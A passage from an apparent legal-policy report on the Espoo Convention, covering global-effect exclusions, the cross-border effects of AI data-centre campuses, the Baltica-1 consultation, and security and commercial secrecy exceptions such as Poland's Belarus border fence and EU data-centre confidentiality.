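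Hinkley also suggests a limit to the Committee's standard. In practice, the standard gives more weight to how bad an accident could plausibly be than to how likely it is. A reactor contains enough radioactive material to contaminate land hundreds of kilometres away, so an official cannot rule out distant harm however good the safety systems are. But even the worst accident at a paper mill would affect a limited area, and if that area doesn't extend across a border, the official can reasonably exclude significant harm.

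### Effects that are exclusively global

Article 1 excludes impacts "exclusively of a global nature", and the obvious example is the warming caused by carbon dioxide. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Poland warms Slovakia no more than a tonne from Peru does. Without the exclusion, every other Party to the convention would count as affected by every large power station.

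The word "exclusively" is hard to apply to a project with both local and global effects. A coal plant, for example, emits carbon dioxide and also sulphur dioxide, which may damage forests in the next country. Judging each effect separately would count only the sulphur dioxide. Judging the plant's impact as a whole would also count the carbon dioxide, because the combined impact is not exclusively global. The first reading is better for deciding whether to notify, since under the second a trivial local effect would make the climate effect count. Once the sulphur dioxide has triggered a notice, there is less reason to exclude the carbon dioxide from the assessment, especially as Article 1 includes "climate" among the things a project can affect.

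A claim based on greenhouse gases alone will usually fail under the Convention because of its exclusion for purely global effects. A low-lying state could argue that climate change harms countries differently, and that the flooding of a particular island is perhaps not a global effect at all. This is a serious argument about fairness, but every global effect is also felt somewhere, so reading the Convention this way would leave almost nothing for the exclusion to cover.

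#### Micronesia and the Prunéřov power station

The Federated States of Micronesia, a group of low-lying and mountainous islands in the western Pacific, made such a claim against a Czech power station more than 11,000 kilometres away. The Czech company ČEZ wanted to rebuild its plant at Prunéřov, which burned lignite, a soft brown coal. Radio Prague's *Small Pacific island challenges Czech plans to extend coal-burning power station* reported during the Copenhagen climate summit that the plant emitted about ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 40 times as much as all of Micronesia.

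On 3 December 2009 Micronesia asked the Czech government to open a cross-border assessment. Micronesia had no rights under the Espoo Convention, because it was not a Party and is outside the UNECE region. It relied on section 11(1)(b) of the Czech Act on Environmental Impact Assessment, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation. InforMEA's *Micronesia Transboundary EIA Request* reports that Micronesia asserted reasonable grounds under this law to believe that the plant's continued operation would affect its territory. In January 2010 Micronesia sent a second letter, asking the government to review whether the rebuilt plant would use the best available technology.

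The ministry granted the request for an assessment and then approved the project. In an April 2010 statement carried by Scoop, Greenpeace called the approval a manipulated political decision and accused the environment minister of disregarding Micronesia's concerns. It argued that by refusing to use the best technology, ČEZ was letting the plant emit more carbon dioxide than necessary.

In Frank Bold's *Climate EIA Precedent*, Micronesia's legal advisers describe the case as the first use of a cross-border assessment by a state that was not geographically close. The case is a precedent for what a national law can allow, but it does not show that the Espoo Convention covers greenhouse gases, because the Czech authorities never had to apply the Convention's definition to Micronesia. They also did not have to decide how much of the harm to its islands one plant had caused. Prunéřov emitted about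 0.03% of the roughly 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that the world was then releasing each year from fossil fuels. Even without the exclusion for global effects, Micronesia would have had trouble showing that the plant was likely to cause it significant harm.

### The local effects of an AI campus

The effects of the one-gigawatt campus on a neighbouring country depend mostly on how the campus gets its electricity and how close it is to the border.

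Air pollution is the most likely reason for a notice. If the campus runs its own gas-fired station all year, the turbines burn about 79 million gigajoules of gas. They emit about 3,200 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year at 40 grams per gigajoule, a plausible rate for modern turbines. These gases irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles, which travel on the wind. With a town just across the border and downwind, an official could hardly rule out significant harm without modelling it first.

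Over a whole year, the backup generators would emit much less than the gas turbines, about 60 tonnes on the test schedule planned at Forssa and at 1,000 grams per gigajoule. But during a long power cut, with every generator at full load, the site would emit about 11 tonnes an hour, roughly 30 times the rate of the turbines. Following Hinkley, the official should consider this rare event as well as the routine tests. A few hours of diesel exhaust is still much less serious than a reactor accident, and the official could probably exclude significant harm beyond the immediate border area.

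Whether water use matters depends on the river. The campus might use 15.8 million cubic metres a year for cooling, an average of half a cubic metre per second. Nobody downstream would notice this in a river carrying 400 cubic metres per second, but it would be a tenth of the flow in a stream that falls to 5 cubic metres per second in a dry summer. The share would probably be higher on hot days, when evaporative cooling uses the most water. Noise from fans and turbines matters only to people living within a few kilometres.

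Effects that pass through a shared electricity grid are harder to fit into the treaty. A new load of 1,250 MW may raise prices in a neighbouring country that belongs to the same market, but the higher price does not count because it does not result from a change to the environment. The extra demand may also cause an old coal plant in the neighbouring country to run for longer and pollute its surroundings. The campus would have helped to cause that environmental harm, but the pollution would come from a plant inside the affected country. That country would have to argue that the harm's physical origin is partly at the campus, and its own power to regulate the coal plant would weaken its case.

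The campus's gas-fired power station would also emit about 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a little under half of what Prunéřov emitted. A notice based only on these emissions would conflict with the exclusion for global effects.

### Harm from the models that a campus trains

A model trained on the campus might help someone break into a hospital's computers in another country or make a biological weapon. Many people consider these possible cross-border harms a better reason for notice than diesel exhaust, but the treaty's definitions make them difficult to include.

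The harm must first be an environmental *impact*, a term that covers effects on human health and safety. A cyberattack that shuts down a bank does not qualify. A released pathogen comes closest to qualifying, because it spreads through air, water or animals and makes people ill. A cyberattack on a hospital is somewhere in between, since patients may die even though their physical surroundings have not changed.

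The proposed activity must also cause the impact. For an AI campus, the authorities approve the construction and operation of buildings, generators and cooling equipment. A model is a file that its developer can copy to other sites. Any harm from it usually depends on a later decision to misuse it or on what it does when running elsewhere. An accident at Hinkley would also involve a chain of events, but the radioactive material would come from the approved plant.

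The definition of *transboundary impact* also requires a physical origin in another Party's area. Suppose a company trains a model in Norway, a customer in Brazil runs it on local machines, and the model damages a water system in Poland. Norway could say that the physical origin is in Brazil. Poland could reply that the origin need only be partly in Norway, where the model was trained. But if training counts as a physical origin, it is hard to see why making the chips should not count too.

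The exclusion for global effects also rules out a disaster that struck every country alike, though not a smaller attack on a single neighbour.

Hinkley concerned only how probable a harm must be for the Convention to require notice. The Committee required notice of a very unlikely accident because its effects might be severe. Someone could use that reasoning to stretch the Convention to cover future AI models, since nobody can exclude severe harm from them either. But the Committee had no need to widen the definitions, because radioactive fallout was already an environmental effect with an obvious physical origin. A reactor's design also limits what it can release, whereas a campus may train many models over its life, none of which exist when the developer applies for a permit. There is no established method for predicting the harm from a model that nobody has designed.

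Article 2(5) has the same problems because it uses the same definition of cross-border harm. A neighbour might still learn something about the AI work if the generators or wells had already triggered a notice. The assessment must describe the project's purpose as well as its equipment, and the two governments may consult on "any other appropriate matters relating to the proposed activity". The neighbour could raise its concerns about the models in that consultation, although the Party of origin could answer that they are not appropriate for an environmental consultation.

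## Notifying and consulting the other country

Articles 3 to 7 of the Espoo Convention set out, in order, the steps that follow once a government decides it must notify another country, from the first letter to monitoring the finished project. They set hardly any deadlines, so a lot depends on what the governments arrange between themselves.

Baltica-1, an offshore wind farm that Poland approved in 2025, went through nearly the whole procedure. It would have up to 60 turbines with a combined capacity of 900 MW, about 75 kilometres north of the Polish coast. The site is 550 metres from Sweden's exclusive economic zone, the area of sea in which Sweden controls the natural resources, and about 2 kilometres from a Swedish protected area for porpoises and seabirds. Most of the case's history is in the *Decision* (2025) of the Regional Director for Environmental Protection in Gdańsk, the authority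 that approved the project's environmental conditions.

| Date | Step | Days after first notice |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | Developer applies for an environmental decision | 43 days before |
| 5 September 2023 | Poland notifies Denmark and Sweden | 0 |
| 11 October 2023 | Poland notifies Finland, at Finland's request | 36 |
| 31 October 2024 | Poland sends the assessment documents | 422 |
| 15 April 2025 | Poland answers Finnish and Swedish comments | 588 |
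| 11 June 2025 | Sweden sends its concluding remarks | 645 |
| 17 October 2025 | Poland issues the decision | 773 |
| 23 January 2026 | Poland sends the decision to the three countries | 871 |

### The notice

Under Article 3, a notice must describe the project and include any available information on its possible cross-border effects. It must also state what kind of decision the authorities may take and give the other country a reasonable time to reply.

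A foreign ministry may find it hard to judge a project from so little information. UNECE's *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention*, which the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden prepared for the 2004 Meeting of the Parties, recommends that the notification also include the fuller information that Article 3 does not require until the other country has agreed to take part, which saves a round of letters. The guidance also recommends informal contact beforehand, so that the other country has time to organise itself.

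The Convention does not specify which office should receive the notice. In practice each Party has a Point of Contact, and the guidance advises sending that office at least a copy. The Finnish Environment Institute took over this role from Finland's environment ministry in 2023, according to the institute's *Transboundary environmental impact assessment*. In Poland, the General Director for Environmental Protection in Warsaw wrote to the other countries about Baltica-1, while the Regional Director in Gdańsk ran the case and made the decision.

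A government must notify the other country no later than it informs its own public, but it is not obvious when the public has been informed. The application for Baltica-1 was on a public online register by 4 August 2023, according to the Regional Director's *Resolution* (2023), which ordered the cross-border procedure. Poland notified Denmark and Sweden on 5 September 2023 and invited its own public to comment on the assessment from 6 May 2025. Poland was therefore at least a month late if the register entry counts as informing the public, but 20 months early if only the invitation to comment counts. The guidance suggests that neighbours agree in advance when to send a notice, preferably before the authorities settle what the assessment will cover.

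The first notice came 773 days (a little over 25 months) before the decision, but Poland had issued a permit for the location in April 2012, more than eleven years before it notified anyone under Article 3. By 2023 Sweden could still influence how Poland built the wind farm, but it was late to argue about the location. A duty to notify before "the decision" can allow such late notice whenever a project needs several permits.

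The Convention also sets no minimum interval between notice and decision. The developer and the authorities needed most of the 773 days to prepare, translate and discuss the assessment. If governments wanted a year's warning of every new AI campus, they would have to write that period into the treaty.

### The reply

A country that declines to take part, or misses the deadline in the notice, loses its right to the assessment documents, consultation, a reasoned decision and any analysis after construction. In either case, the Party of origin may follow its national law in deciding whether to carry out an assessment, and it does not have to send a reminder.

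These are severe consequences for missing a deadline that the Party of origin sets and that need only be "reasonable" given the nature of the project. The guidance asks countries to reply even when they are not interested, so that the Party of origin can proceed without waiting.

For Baltica-1, Denmark accepted after 31 days and Sweden after 36. Poland had also told Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia about the project, without formally treating them as affected. They declined after 34, 38 and 42 days, but still sent suggestions about what the assessment should cover. All five replies would have missed a strict 30-day deadline.

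Finland took longer because the Finnish Environment Institute held a 19-day consultation with the Finnish public before accepting on 4 December 2023, 54 days after the notice. The institute's *Response to Poland's letter to Finland regarding consultation* (2025) dates the notice to 11 October. The Polish decision gives 11 September, presumably by mistake, since Finland did not ask for a notice until 25 September.

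### Documents, languages and public comment

The Party of origin must then send the assessment documents, and both governments must arrange for people in the affected area to see them and comment. Article 4 requires them to do this "within a reasonable time" before the final decision. It does not specify how many weeks people should have or what language the documents should be in.

A resident who cannot read the assessment can hardly object to it. The guidance recommends translating at least parts of the documents into the affected country's language, and notes that even small differences between related languages, such as the Scandinavian or Slavic ones, can discourage people from taking part. Developers often pay for the translation, under the polluter-pays principle.

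Poland required the developer of Baltica-1 to supply the translations. The full report was available in Polish and English, and a separate report on the cross-border effects was also available in Danish, Finnish and Swedish. These versions took about ten weeks to prepare after the Regional Director asked for them. A Swedish fisherman could read about the effects on Swedish waters in his own language, but would have needed English or Polish to check the underlying surveys.

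The two governments share responsibility for public comment, so they must decide who will publicize the consultation and collect the comments. An authority in the affected country knows the local newspapers and websites, but passing comments through it takes time. Comments sent directly to the Party of origin arrive sooner, but a foreign authority may advertise the consultation where few people in the affected country will see it. The guidance suggests that the two governments could divide the tasks.

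Finland gave the public and authorities 45 days to comment on the Baltica-1 documents and received eight statements. The seven that the institute summarised came from public bodies, and three of those had no comments. Poland held two 30-day consultations for its own public and received no comments. Most responses therefore came from agencies rather than the public, although the conservation group BirdLife Sweden objected forcefully.

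The Finnish agencies raised matters that a Polish official could easily have missed. The fisheries authority pointed out that the fishing survey seemed to have counted only Polish vessels, and that all cod in the Baltic depend on spawning grounds in the south. The meteorological institute was worried about drifting instruments that measure sea conditions. The Finnish-Swedish commission for the Torne noted that salmon from the river might swim through the site, hundreds of kilometres away.

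### Consultation

Article 5 requires the Party of origin to start consultations "without undue delay" after the documents are complete. The governments may discuss alternatives, measures to reduce the harm, and how to monitor whether those measures work. They must agree at the start on a reasonable length for the talks.

Article 5 does not require a meeting. The guidance accepts written consultation, although it recommends involving technical experts and officials senior enough to represent their states. The governments consulted on Baltica-1 entirely by letter, and the process was slow. Finland sent its comments on 10 January 2025. Warsaw forwarded them to Gdańsk, which passed them to the developer, Baltica-1 Offshore Wind Farm. The developer had them translated and wrote the *Response to comments from the Finnish parties*. The answers went back by the same route, and Poland sent them to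 Finland in a letter dated 15 April, 95 days after Finland had written.

Denmark had no comments on the documents. In a second *Response* (2025), dated 15 May, the Finnish Environment Institute accepted Poland's answers and said it did not need a meeting. On the same day Sweden called the answers unsatisfactory and asked for a meeting of experts. It dropped that request in June and sent a list of remaining concerns instead. On 4 July Poland told Sweden the next step would be the decision.

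### The decision and "due account"

No affected Party can veto a project. The strongest duty on the final decision, in Article 6, is that the Party of origin must take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the outcome of the consultations. The guidance confirms that the authorities need not follow a neighbour's requests, but says that they should treat comments from both sides of the border equally.

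Even before the Espoo Convention, international law did not usually require a country to get its neighbour's consent. In the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957, a tribunal held that France had to consider Spain's interests when diverting water from a shared river system, but did not need Spain's agreement. Few governments would join a treaty that let a neighbour block their power stations. But a country that expects the Party of origin to proceed anyway has less reason to spend months on comments.

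The treatment of Sweden's objections to Baltica-1 gives some idea of what "due account" can achieve:

- **Porpoises:** The developer had offered to limit the noise of driving foundations into the seabed from June to August. After Sweden's comments, the limit applied all year. It is set at the level that can cause temporary hearing loss in porpoises, and the developer must measure it at the edge of the Swedish protected area and stop work if the noise exceeds it.
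- **Birds:** BirdLife Sweden wanted a system to stop the turbines when there was a high risk of mass collisions, and was particularly concerned about the long-tailed duck. The Regional Director required a system for slowing or stopping turbines during heavy crane migration. For the ducks, it relied on surveys that found fewer than 50 per square kilometre, less than half the usual density at important wintering grounds.
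- **Location:** Kalmar's regional council wanted to keep underwater banks free of development because of their importance to marine life. The Regional Director replied that the site complied with Poland's 2021 plan for its sea areas.

Sweden therefore gained a real improvement on noise, part of what it wanted for birds and nothing on location. Poland also benefited from disagreement among the Swedish bodies. The Regional Director pointed out that Sweden's marine and water agency had accepted the noise limit, and that Sweden's environmental protection agency had not raised the concerns about ducks. If a country forwards every comment without saying which ones it supports, the other government can more easily choose among them.

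The marine agency had also asked Poland to avoid, as far as possible, noisy foundation work near the protected area during the porpoises' breeding season. The conditions do not include this restriction. To protect wintering birds, they normally allow this work in shallower water only from May to November, although the surveys detected porpoises at the site more often in summer and autumn. The year-round noise limit reduces the conflict, but the decision still had to weigh protecting the birds against protecting the porpoises.

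The Convention sets no deadline for sending the decision and its reasons to the other country. Poland's letter, Zarzecka's *Project consisting in the construction of the offshore wind farm 'Baltica-1'* (2026), went out 98 days after the decision, with translations into English and the three affected countries' languages. In that time the Regional Director issued three decisions correcting or supplementing the original, which may explain part of the delay. The original decision was enforceable immediately, although the developer still needed a building permit. The Finnish Environment Institute's public announcement in Swedish, *Kungörelse av beslut om miljövillkor för havsbaserade vindkraftsparken Baltica-1 i Polen* (2026), appeared on 29 January, two days after Finland received the documents.

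### After the decision

Some of the details that matter most to Sweden are still unsettled. Poland requires a second assessment before the developer can obtain a building permit. It will cover the foundations, turbine positions, noise reduction, the risk of bird collisions, and whether to stop turbines for other species as well as cranes. But the Regional Director ruled that this assessment need not include a cross-border procedure.

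Article 6 partly covers this gap. If either country obtains new information about significant cross-border harm before work starts, and that information could have materially affected the decision, it must tell the other at once. Either country can then demand consultations on whether to revise the decision. This helps Sweden only if somebody recognises that the information could have materially affected the decision.

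Under Article 7, if either country asks, the two governments must decide whether to carry out a post-project analysis, which means monitoring the finished project and looking for cross-border harm. They can also use it to check whether the operator is meeting its conditions and whether the original predictions were right. If the analysis gives either country reasonable grounds to suspect significant harm, that country must inform the other, and they must consult about what to do.

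Poland has ordered monitoring of Baltica-1 under its own law. The developer must look for porpoises throughout construction and for at least two years afterwards, monitor bats for three years, and survey life on the underwater structures after one, five and ten years. It must send the results to the Regional Director, but no condition requires it to send them to Sweden. Sweden may therefore have to ask for data collected at the edge of its own protected area.

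### Precautionary notice

Finland took part in the Baltica-1 case because Poland informed more countries than it thought it had to. On 5 September 2023, the day it formally notified Denmark and Sweden, Poland also sent information to Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania for transparency. Finland replied within three weeks that it wanted a formal notice, and received one. Distance alone would not have suggested that Finland would take part. Åland, the Finnish island region in the Baltic, declined to comment because it was more than 400 kilometres from the site.

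Poland had done something similar a year earlier for Bałtyk I, a separate wind farm planned 1.4 kilometres from Baltica-1. It sent Denmark and Sweden the *Notification pursuant to Article 3 of the Espoo Convention* (2022) from the General Director's office (GDOŚ). On the same day it sent an ordinary information letter, GDOŚ's *Information on the planned offshore wind farm project named 'Baltica 1 OWF'* (2022), about possible effects on countries where it had identified no significant harm. Both letters call Bałtyk I "Baltica 1 OWF", so anyone searching for the first notice of Baltica-1 by name can easily find the wrong one, dated more than a year too early. A register of AI campuses would need a permanent number for each site, since companies often rename their projects.

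The Lithuanian Ministry of Environment sends similar letters even about some projects that are highly unlikely to affect other countries. The UNECE guidance supports this approach, warning that governments may otherwise be embarrassed when a neighbour demands information after the assessment is over.

An information letter gives the recipient no right to documents or consultation, but it lets the recipient correct the sender's judgement about who may be affected. It can also be enough for a country that only wants to follow events. Neither Finland nor Lithuania was an affected Party for Baltic East, another Polish wind farm, but Finland asked for the final decision and Lithuania for news of the project's progress and grid connection. Toryfter-Szumańska's *Offshore Wind Farm Baltic East in area 46.E.1* (2025) conveyed the decision to both countries, with an English translation, 32 days after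 the Regional Director issued it. The affected Parties in the Baltica-1 case waited three times as long, though they received translations into their own languages.

A small ministry that receives dozens of letters about harmless projects may overlook the one that matters. This is less likely if each letter includes a short description and a map, and makes clear whether it is a formal notice with a deadline.

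### How well the procedure works

Figures on the system as a whole are limited. UN Today counts more than 1,000 cases, including those under the sister Protocol. That is roughly 35 a year since the Convention entered into force, or less than one a year for each Party. The Finnish Environment Institute reports a dramatic increase in recent years because of the shift to cleaner energy, but gives no figure. Lithuania's public list combines formal notifications with information letters, so counting its entries would overstate the number of Espoo procedures.

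Response times are easier to find for individual projects. In the Baltica-1 case, the first replies mostly took between one and two months. Denmark took 67 days to respond to the full documents, and Finland took 71. A government planning a cross-border procedure should probably allow at least two months for each round, plus time for translation. But all the participating countries are EU members, and the EIA Directive imposes similar duties on them. Baltica-1 is therefore weak evidence of how the Convention works between countries that do not share a court or are on bad terms.

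Some complaints have persisted. The 2004 guidance mentions differences between national laws, poor organisation within governments, translation, and the difficulty of identifying alternatives to a project. In June 2026, when a UNECE working group discussed a draft of the eighth review of the Convention's implementation, Belarus wanted to add a passage about unclear provisions. The EU was willing to say that several Parties had reported difficulties for this reason, but it feared that Belarus's wording could become an excuse for poor implementation. It suggested exchanging good practice and, if necessary, writing more specific guidance.

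The reviews depend on what governments report about themselves. UNECE's *Review of Implementation of the Convention* (2008), which covers 2003 to 2005, summarised their answers to a questionnaire, and the Parties still use questionnaires. The answers are useful for learning where officials struggle but less reliable for counting cases, because Poland, Denmark, Finland and Sweden could each report the same project, Baltica-1, as one procedure.

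The bigger problem is that the statistics leave out projects that no government notified. If an official wrongly decides that a plant will not affect another country, the government sends no notice and has no procedure to report. Britain's approval of Hinkley Point C would have looked like an ordinary domestic case if nobody abroad had complained. A country that reports few procedures may have few harmful projects near its borders, or it may be failing to notify its neighbours, and readers cannot tell which from its own answers.

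The figures also omit countries outside the Convention, such as Russia. By the Regional Director's measurements, Baltica-1 is 84 kilometres from Russia's zone and 93 kilometres from Lithuania's. Lithuania received a letter, but the decision does not mention one to Russia.

Permits would be a better starting point for measuring compliance. An auditor could list every Appendix I project that a country approved within 50 kilometres of a border over five years, then check how many led to a notice. Some of the projects without a notice would be harmless, and the 50-kilometre limit would miss projects with more distant effects, such as those on migrating fish. But the government would at least have to explain why it had not sent the missing notices.

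## Withholding information for security or commercial reasons

Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention lets a government withhold some information from its neighbour. It preserves each Party's right to apply its own secrecy rules to facts whose release would damage national security or expose business secrets. A chemical company could rely on it to keep a production process out of the assessment documents, and a defence ministry could do the same for the layout of a fuel depot.

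Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention lets a government withhold information only if a domestic rule or accepted legal practice protects it and supplying it would harm industrial and commercial secrecy or national security. The Convention does not specify who judges the harm, and it does not require a government that withholds something to tell its neighbour that it has done so.

### Withholding facts or exempting a project

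Suppose an air base near a border needs its own 400 MW combustion plant. If Article 2(8) protects only particular facts, the government must still notify the neighbour and describe the plant's fuel, chimneys and emissions, but it can leave out which radars and hangars the plant supplies. If Article 2(8) exempts whole projects, the government doesn't have to tell the neighbour anything about the plant.

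Some environmentalists and some governments accept the wider exemption. In *Espoo Convention*, an article for a group that studies the environmental damage of the war in Ukraine, Tsybulska (2026) writes that the paragraph allows states to restrict how the Convention applies to projects related to national security.

The wording of Article 2(8) weighs against this, because it lets national law protect information, not projects such as power plants. Older texts show how negotiators write a wider exemption when they want one. The EU's first EIA Directive, of 1985, excluded national defence projects entirely and covered industrial and commercial secrecy in a separate provision. The security article of the GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, likewise separates a state's right to withhold information from its right to take action it considers necessary. The Espoo Convention has only the provision on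 information.

Still, there is a case for the wider exemption. If a project's existence is secret, even a one-line notice gives it away. That argument holds for a hidden bunker, but not for a project that the government has announced or that anyone can see from the road. A government may also worry less about the notice than about the consultation that follows, when the neighbour can ask why the plant has to be where it is. The true reason may be military, but Article 2(8) would let the government withhold it and still discuss the plant's air pollution.

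### The barrier in the Białowieża Forest

Poland relied on Article 2(8) to defend the fence it built on its border with Belarus in 2022, partly through the Białowieża Forest. Large numbers of migrants had crossed from Belarus, which Poland accused of sending them. According to Euronews' *Poland to tighten controls on Belarus border* (2024), the fence is 186 km long and cost more than €350 million.

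Belarus complained in April 2023, about nine months after Poland had finished the main structure. According to UNECE's report of the Implementation Committee's session later that year, Poland based its security defence on Article 2(8), which it read as letting national laws take precedence over the Convention. Belarus rejected this.

The Committee asked Poland to specify in detail its security reasons for not notifying Belarus and for not entering into consultations, which suggests that a state has to justify its use of Article 2(8). It also asked for an English translation of the law under which Poland had built the barrier. This request was sensible because Article 2(8) preserves national laws that protect information, so a law that only speeds up construction would not help Poland.

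Poland could not keep the fence secret from Belarus, because Belarusian border guards could see its route and height and journalists reported its length and cost. Poland could reasonably have withheld the positions of its cameras and sensors, but an Article 3 notice would not have had to include them. Poland could justify sending no notice only if Article 2(8) exempted the whole project.

There was also harm to wildlife to discuss. In *Decyzja : 46 COM 7B.50* (2024), the World Heritage Committee, the UNESCO body responsible for the site, cites a monitoring mission's conclusions that Belarus's older barrier had already hindered animals without stopping them completely, and that most could no longer cross once the Polish one was in place.

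Some European institutions were more lenient with Poland. The Council of Europe's *Fence Construction on the Polish-Belarusian Border* records that the bureau of the Bern Convention, a wildlife treaty, dismissed a complaint in autumn 2022 because it was satisfied with the government's response. In a Council of Europe document, Poland stated that its General Director for Environmental Protection had attended every meeting of the team planning the barrier and recommended ways to reduce the damage. The same office sends Poland's Espoo notices, so the officials who would have notified Belarus knew about the project throughout.

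A similar dispute arose under EU nature law over whether a government must prove a security claim. In May 2022 the EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, said that member states could invoke "overriding public safety" to justify damaging protected habitats, according to EUobserver's *EU 'foot dragging' on Poland border wall with Belarus*. Greenpeace's *Stop the wall at the Polish-Belarusian border* (2022) replied in effect that Poland had to demonstrate the need in a proper assessment rather than assume it.

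#### The Committee's findings and the EU's response

The Implementation Committee had completed findings and recommendations on Poland's compliance by September 2025. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the thirteenth meeting* (2025) lists them, by title only, among the documents for governments to discuss that December. The EU's reaction suggests that the Committee had not accepted Poland's defence. In a June 2026 statement to a UNECE working group, the EU and its member states recalled their earlier position on the findings. They gave full support to East Shield, Poland's programme of fortifications on its eastern border, and stressed that "such projects are covered by Article 2(8)". They would have had little need to stress this if the Committee had agreed with them.

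The statement gave no reason why a paragraph about information should cover a fortification. Their view still carries weight because the EU and its 27 member states are 28 of the Convention's 45 Parties. Under the general law of treaties, however, later practice can help settle what a treaty means only if it shows that the parties agree, and Belarus plainly disagrees.

The Parties were due to consider compliance decisions at their December 2026 meeting, but it is not yet clear what they decided about Poland. The underlying dispute was still open in the summer. Belarus asked for mediation over the forest on 24 July, according to Reform.news' *Belarus Asks UNESCO to Mediate Dialogue With Poland*. By then, the UNESCO World Heritage Committee's *Decyzja : 47 COM 7B.19* (2025) had also expressed deep concern about the potential effects of East Shield, the new fortifications.

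### The dispute over data-center secrecy in the EU

Companies also want secrecy, and in the EU they obtained it for data centers. Operators must report energy and water figures to a European database, but Article 5 of the regulation governing it keeps figures for individual sites confidential. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by British barristers, notes that the European Commission can see the figures for every site, while each government can see only those for sites in its own territory. The Swedish government therefore cannot use the database to look up a campus on the Finnish side of the Torne River.

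In April 2026 The Journal's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, part of an investigation led by the journalism group Investigate Europe, reported that the rule came from industry. During the consultation on the regulation, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, both asked for the same new article, which would make site-level information confidential. The Commission's final text of March 2024 contained it almost word for word. Early in 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to stress that they had to keep the figures confidential.

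Microsoft told the reporters that it supported greater transparency while protecting confidential business information. DigitalEurope did not respond. Landmark Chambers notes that the Commission consulted much more widely and rejected other changes that Microsoft and DigitalEurope had suggested.

Microsoft argued on competition grounds that figures on electricity use and data traffic show rivals which markets are busiest, and so where to invest. Its security concerns were mainly about the traffic figures. An attacker who knows a site's total bandwidth can estimate how much traffic would overwhelm it, and one with detailed figures on data flows can check whether an attack is working. Microsoft also feared that electricity figures would help attackers identify strategically important sites, including discreet ones that hold government data.

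These are good reasons to protect bandwidth but much weaker reasons to protect a site's annual water use, yet the rule covers both. In the regulation, the Commission justifies the secrecy only by operators' commercial interests, not by security. According to The Journal's sources, the Commission's internal position is that publicity might discourage operators from reporting altogether. But even with secrecy guaranteed, only about 770 data centers, 38% of those eligible, have reported.

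#### Whether the rule breaches the Aarhus Convention

Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, told the investigation that the blanket clause "is clearly in violation" of EU transparency rules and the Aarhus Convention. Aarhus lets authorities withhold commercial information to protect a legitimate economic interest, but they must interpret this exception narrowly, weigh it against the public interest in disclosure, and release emissions information relevant to protecting the environment.

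Landmark Chambers also doubts that the data-center rule is compatible with Aarhus, because it leaves no room to weigh competing interests. In case C-266/09, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must balance the interests in each individual case, even if legislation gives them general criteria. Similarly, the Aarhus compliance committee found that Slovakia had breached the Convention after its nuclear authority declared whole categories of information confidential, including information about a power plant's water supply. The barristers expect the data-center rule to face trouble if someone brings a complaint.

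Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention has none of these safeguards. It does not require a government to weigh its neighbour's interest in knowing, and it makes no special provision for emissions. However, most Espoo Parties have also joined Aarhus, which gives people a right to request information wherever they live. A resident of Sweden could therefore ask a Finnish authority for a campus's emissions data even if Finland's notice to Sweden had omitted it.

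### When governments call a campus strategic

Governments will probably make more security claims about AI campuses. Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and in July 2025 an American executive order told the Defense Department to identify land on military bases that it could lease for them. *Threats to conservation from national security interests* observes that what counts as national security appears to have fewer limits, and cites Poland's wall as an example of infrastructure that states defend on security grounds.

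If the EU is right about border projects, a government could argue that a campus is strategic and that Article 2(8) therefore exempts it from the duty to notify. The exception could exempt the sites that other states most want to hear about, because those are also the easiest to call strategic.

An exception for information would be harder to abuse, because the government would have to identify facts whose release would do harm, and calling the campus strategic would not be enough. It would have trouble showing harm from the release of facts that a foreign official could find in a planning file or see in a satellite image.

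### Which facts are sensitive

The following list ranks the items that a notice of an AI campus might contain, roughly from least to most sensitive. The ranking is a judgement and assumes that the developer has already applied for a permit.

| Item | What outsiders can learn anyway | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Planning files, then satellite images | Low |
| Operator | Planning files, though sometimes only a subsidiary's name | Low, but higher for the names of customers |
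| Power | Permits for generators and grid connections, and the size of the cooling plant | Low as a rounded total |
| Date | Progress of construction, but not when the chips start work | Low for a year, medium for an exact date |
| Purpose | Very little, and the purpose can change | Low for a general description, high for a military use |
| Chip type | Almost nothing from outside | High |
| Network design | Some of the cables entering the site | High |

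Finland's public assessment of the data center planned at Forssa illustrates how much a planning file can reveal. A reader can work out from the generators in the larger version that the whole site would draw about 1,070 MW at full load. If a fifth of that went to cooling and other overhead, the IT power would be about 860 MW. This method would underestimate the power of a site whose generators covered only part of its load, but a reader could then use the grid connection instead.

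Chip type is more sensitive because it lets a reader estimate computing capacity from power. Suppose a campus has 1 GW of IT power, and each chip uses 2 kW including its share of the servers and network. The campus then has room for 500,000 chips. Its capacity is 1 million H100-equivalents if each chip is as fast as two H100s, and 2.5 million if each is as fast as five. A rival company or a foreign army would want to know the chip type for this reason. But it may be of little use to them in an early notice, because the operator can change its chip order long after the government sends the notice.

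Network design is how the operator connects the chips to one another and the campus to other sites. Other states have good reason to ask about it because it helps show whether several halls or campuses can work on a single training run. But it also shows a saboteur which cables matter most, and Microsoft's point about bandwidth also applies.

The ranking would be different before the developer applies for a permit. At that stage, even the location may be a commercial secret, because landowners might raise their prices and competitors might ask for the same grid capacity. An Espoo notice can usually avoid this problem because a government may wait to send it until it informs its own public, but a duty to give a year's warning before the application could not.

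### Whether a short notice would survive

A notice for the one-gigawatt campus on the Torne could contain only five items: the municipality, the operator's legal name, the IT power to the nearest 100 MW, the expected year of opening, and a general purpose such as "AI training and cloud services". If the security exception covered only information that would be harmful to disclose, Finland could hardly use it to withhold these facts from Sweden, whose officials could read the planning file or see the site from across the river.

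A campus that an army builds on its own base is a harder case. The planning file may be secret, and satellite images show substations and cooling equipment but not who uses the computers. The government could probably justify withholding the campus's purpose, and perhaps its operator, while still reporting the location and approximate power.

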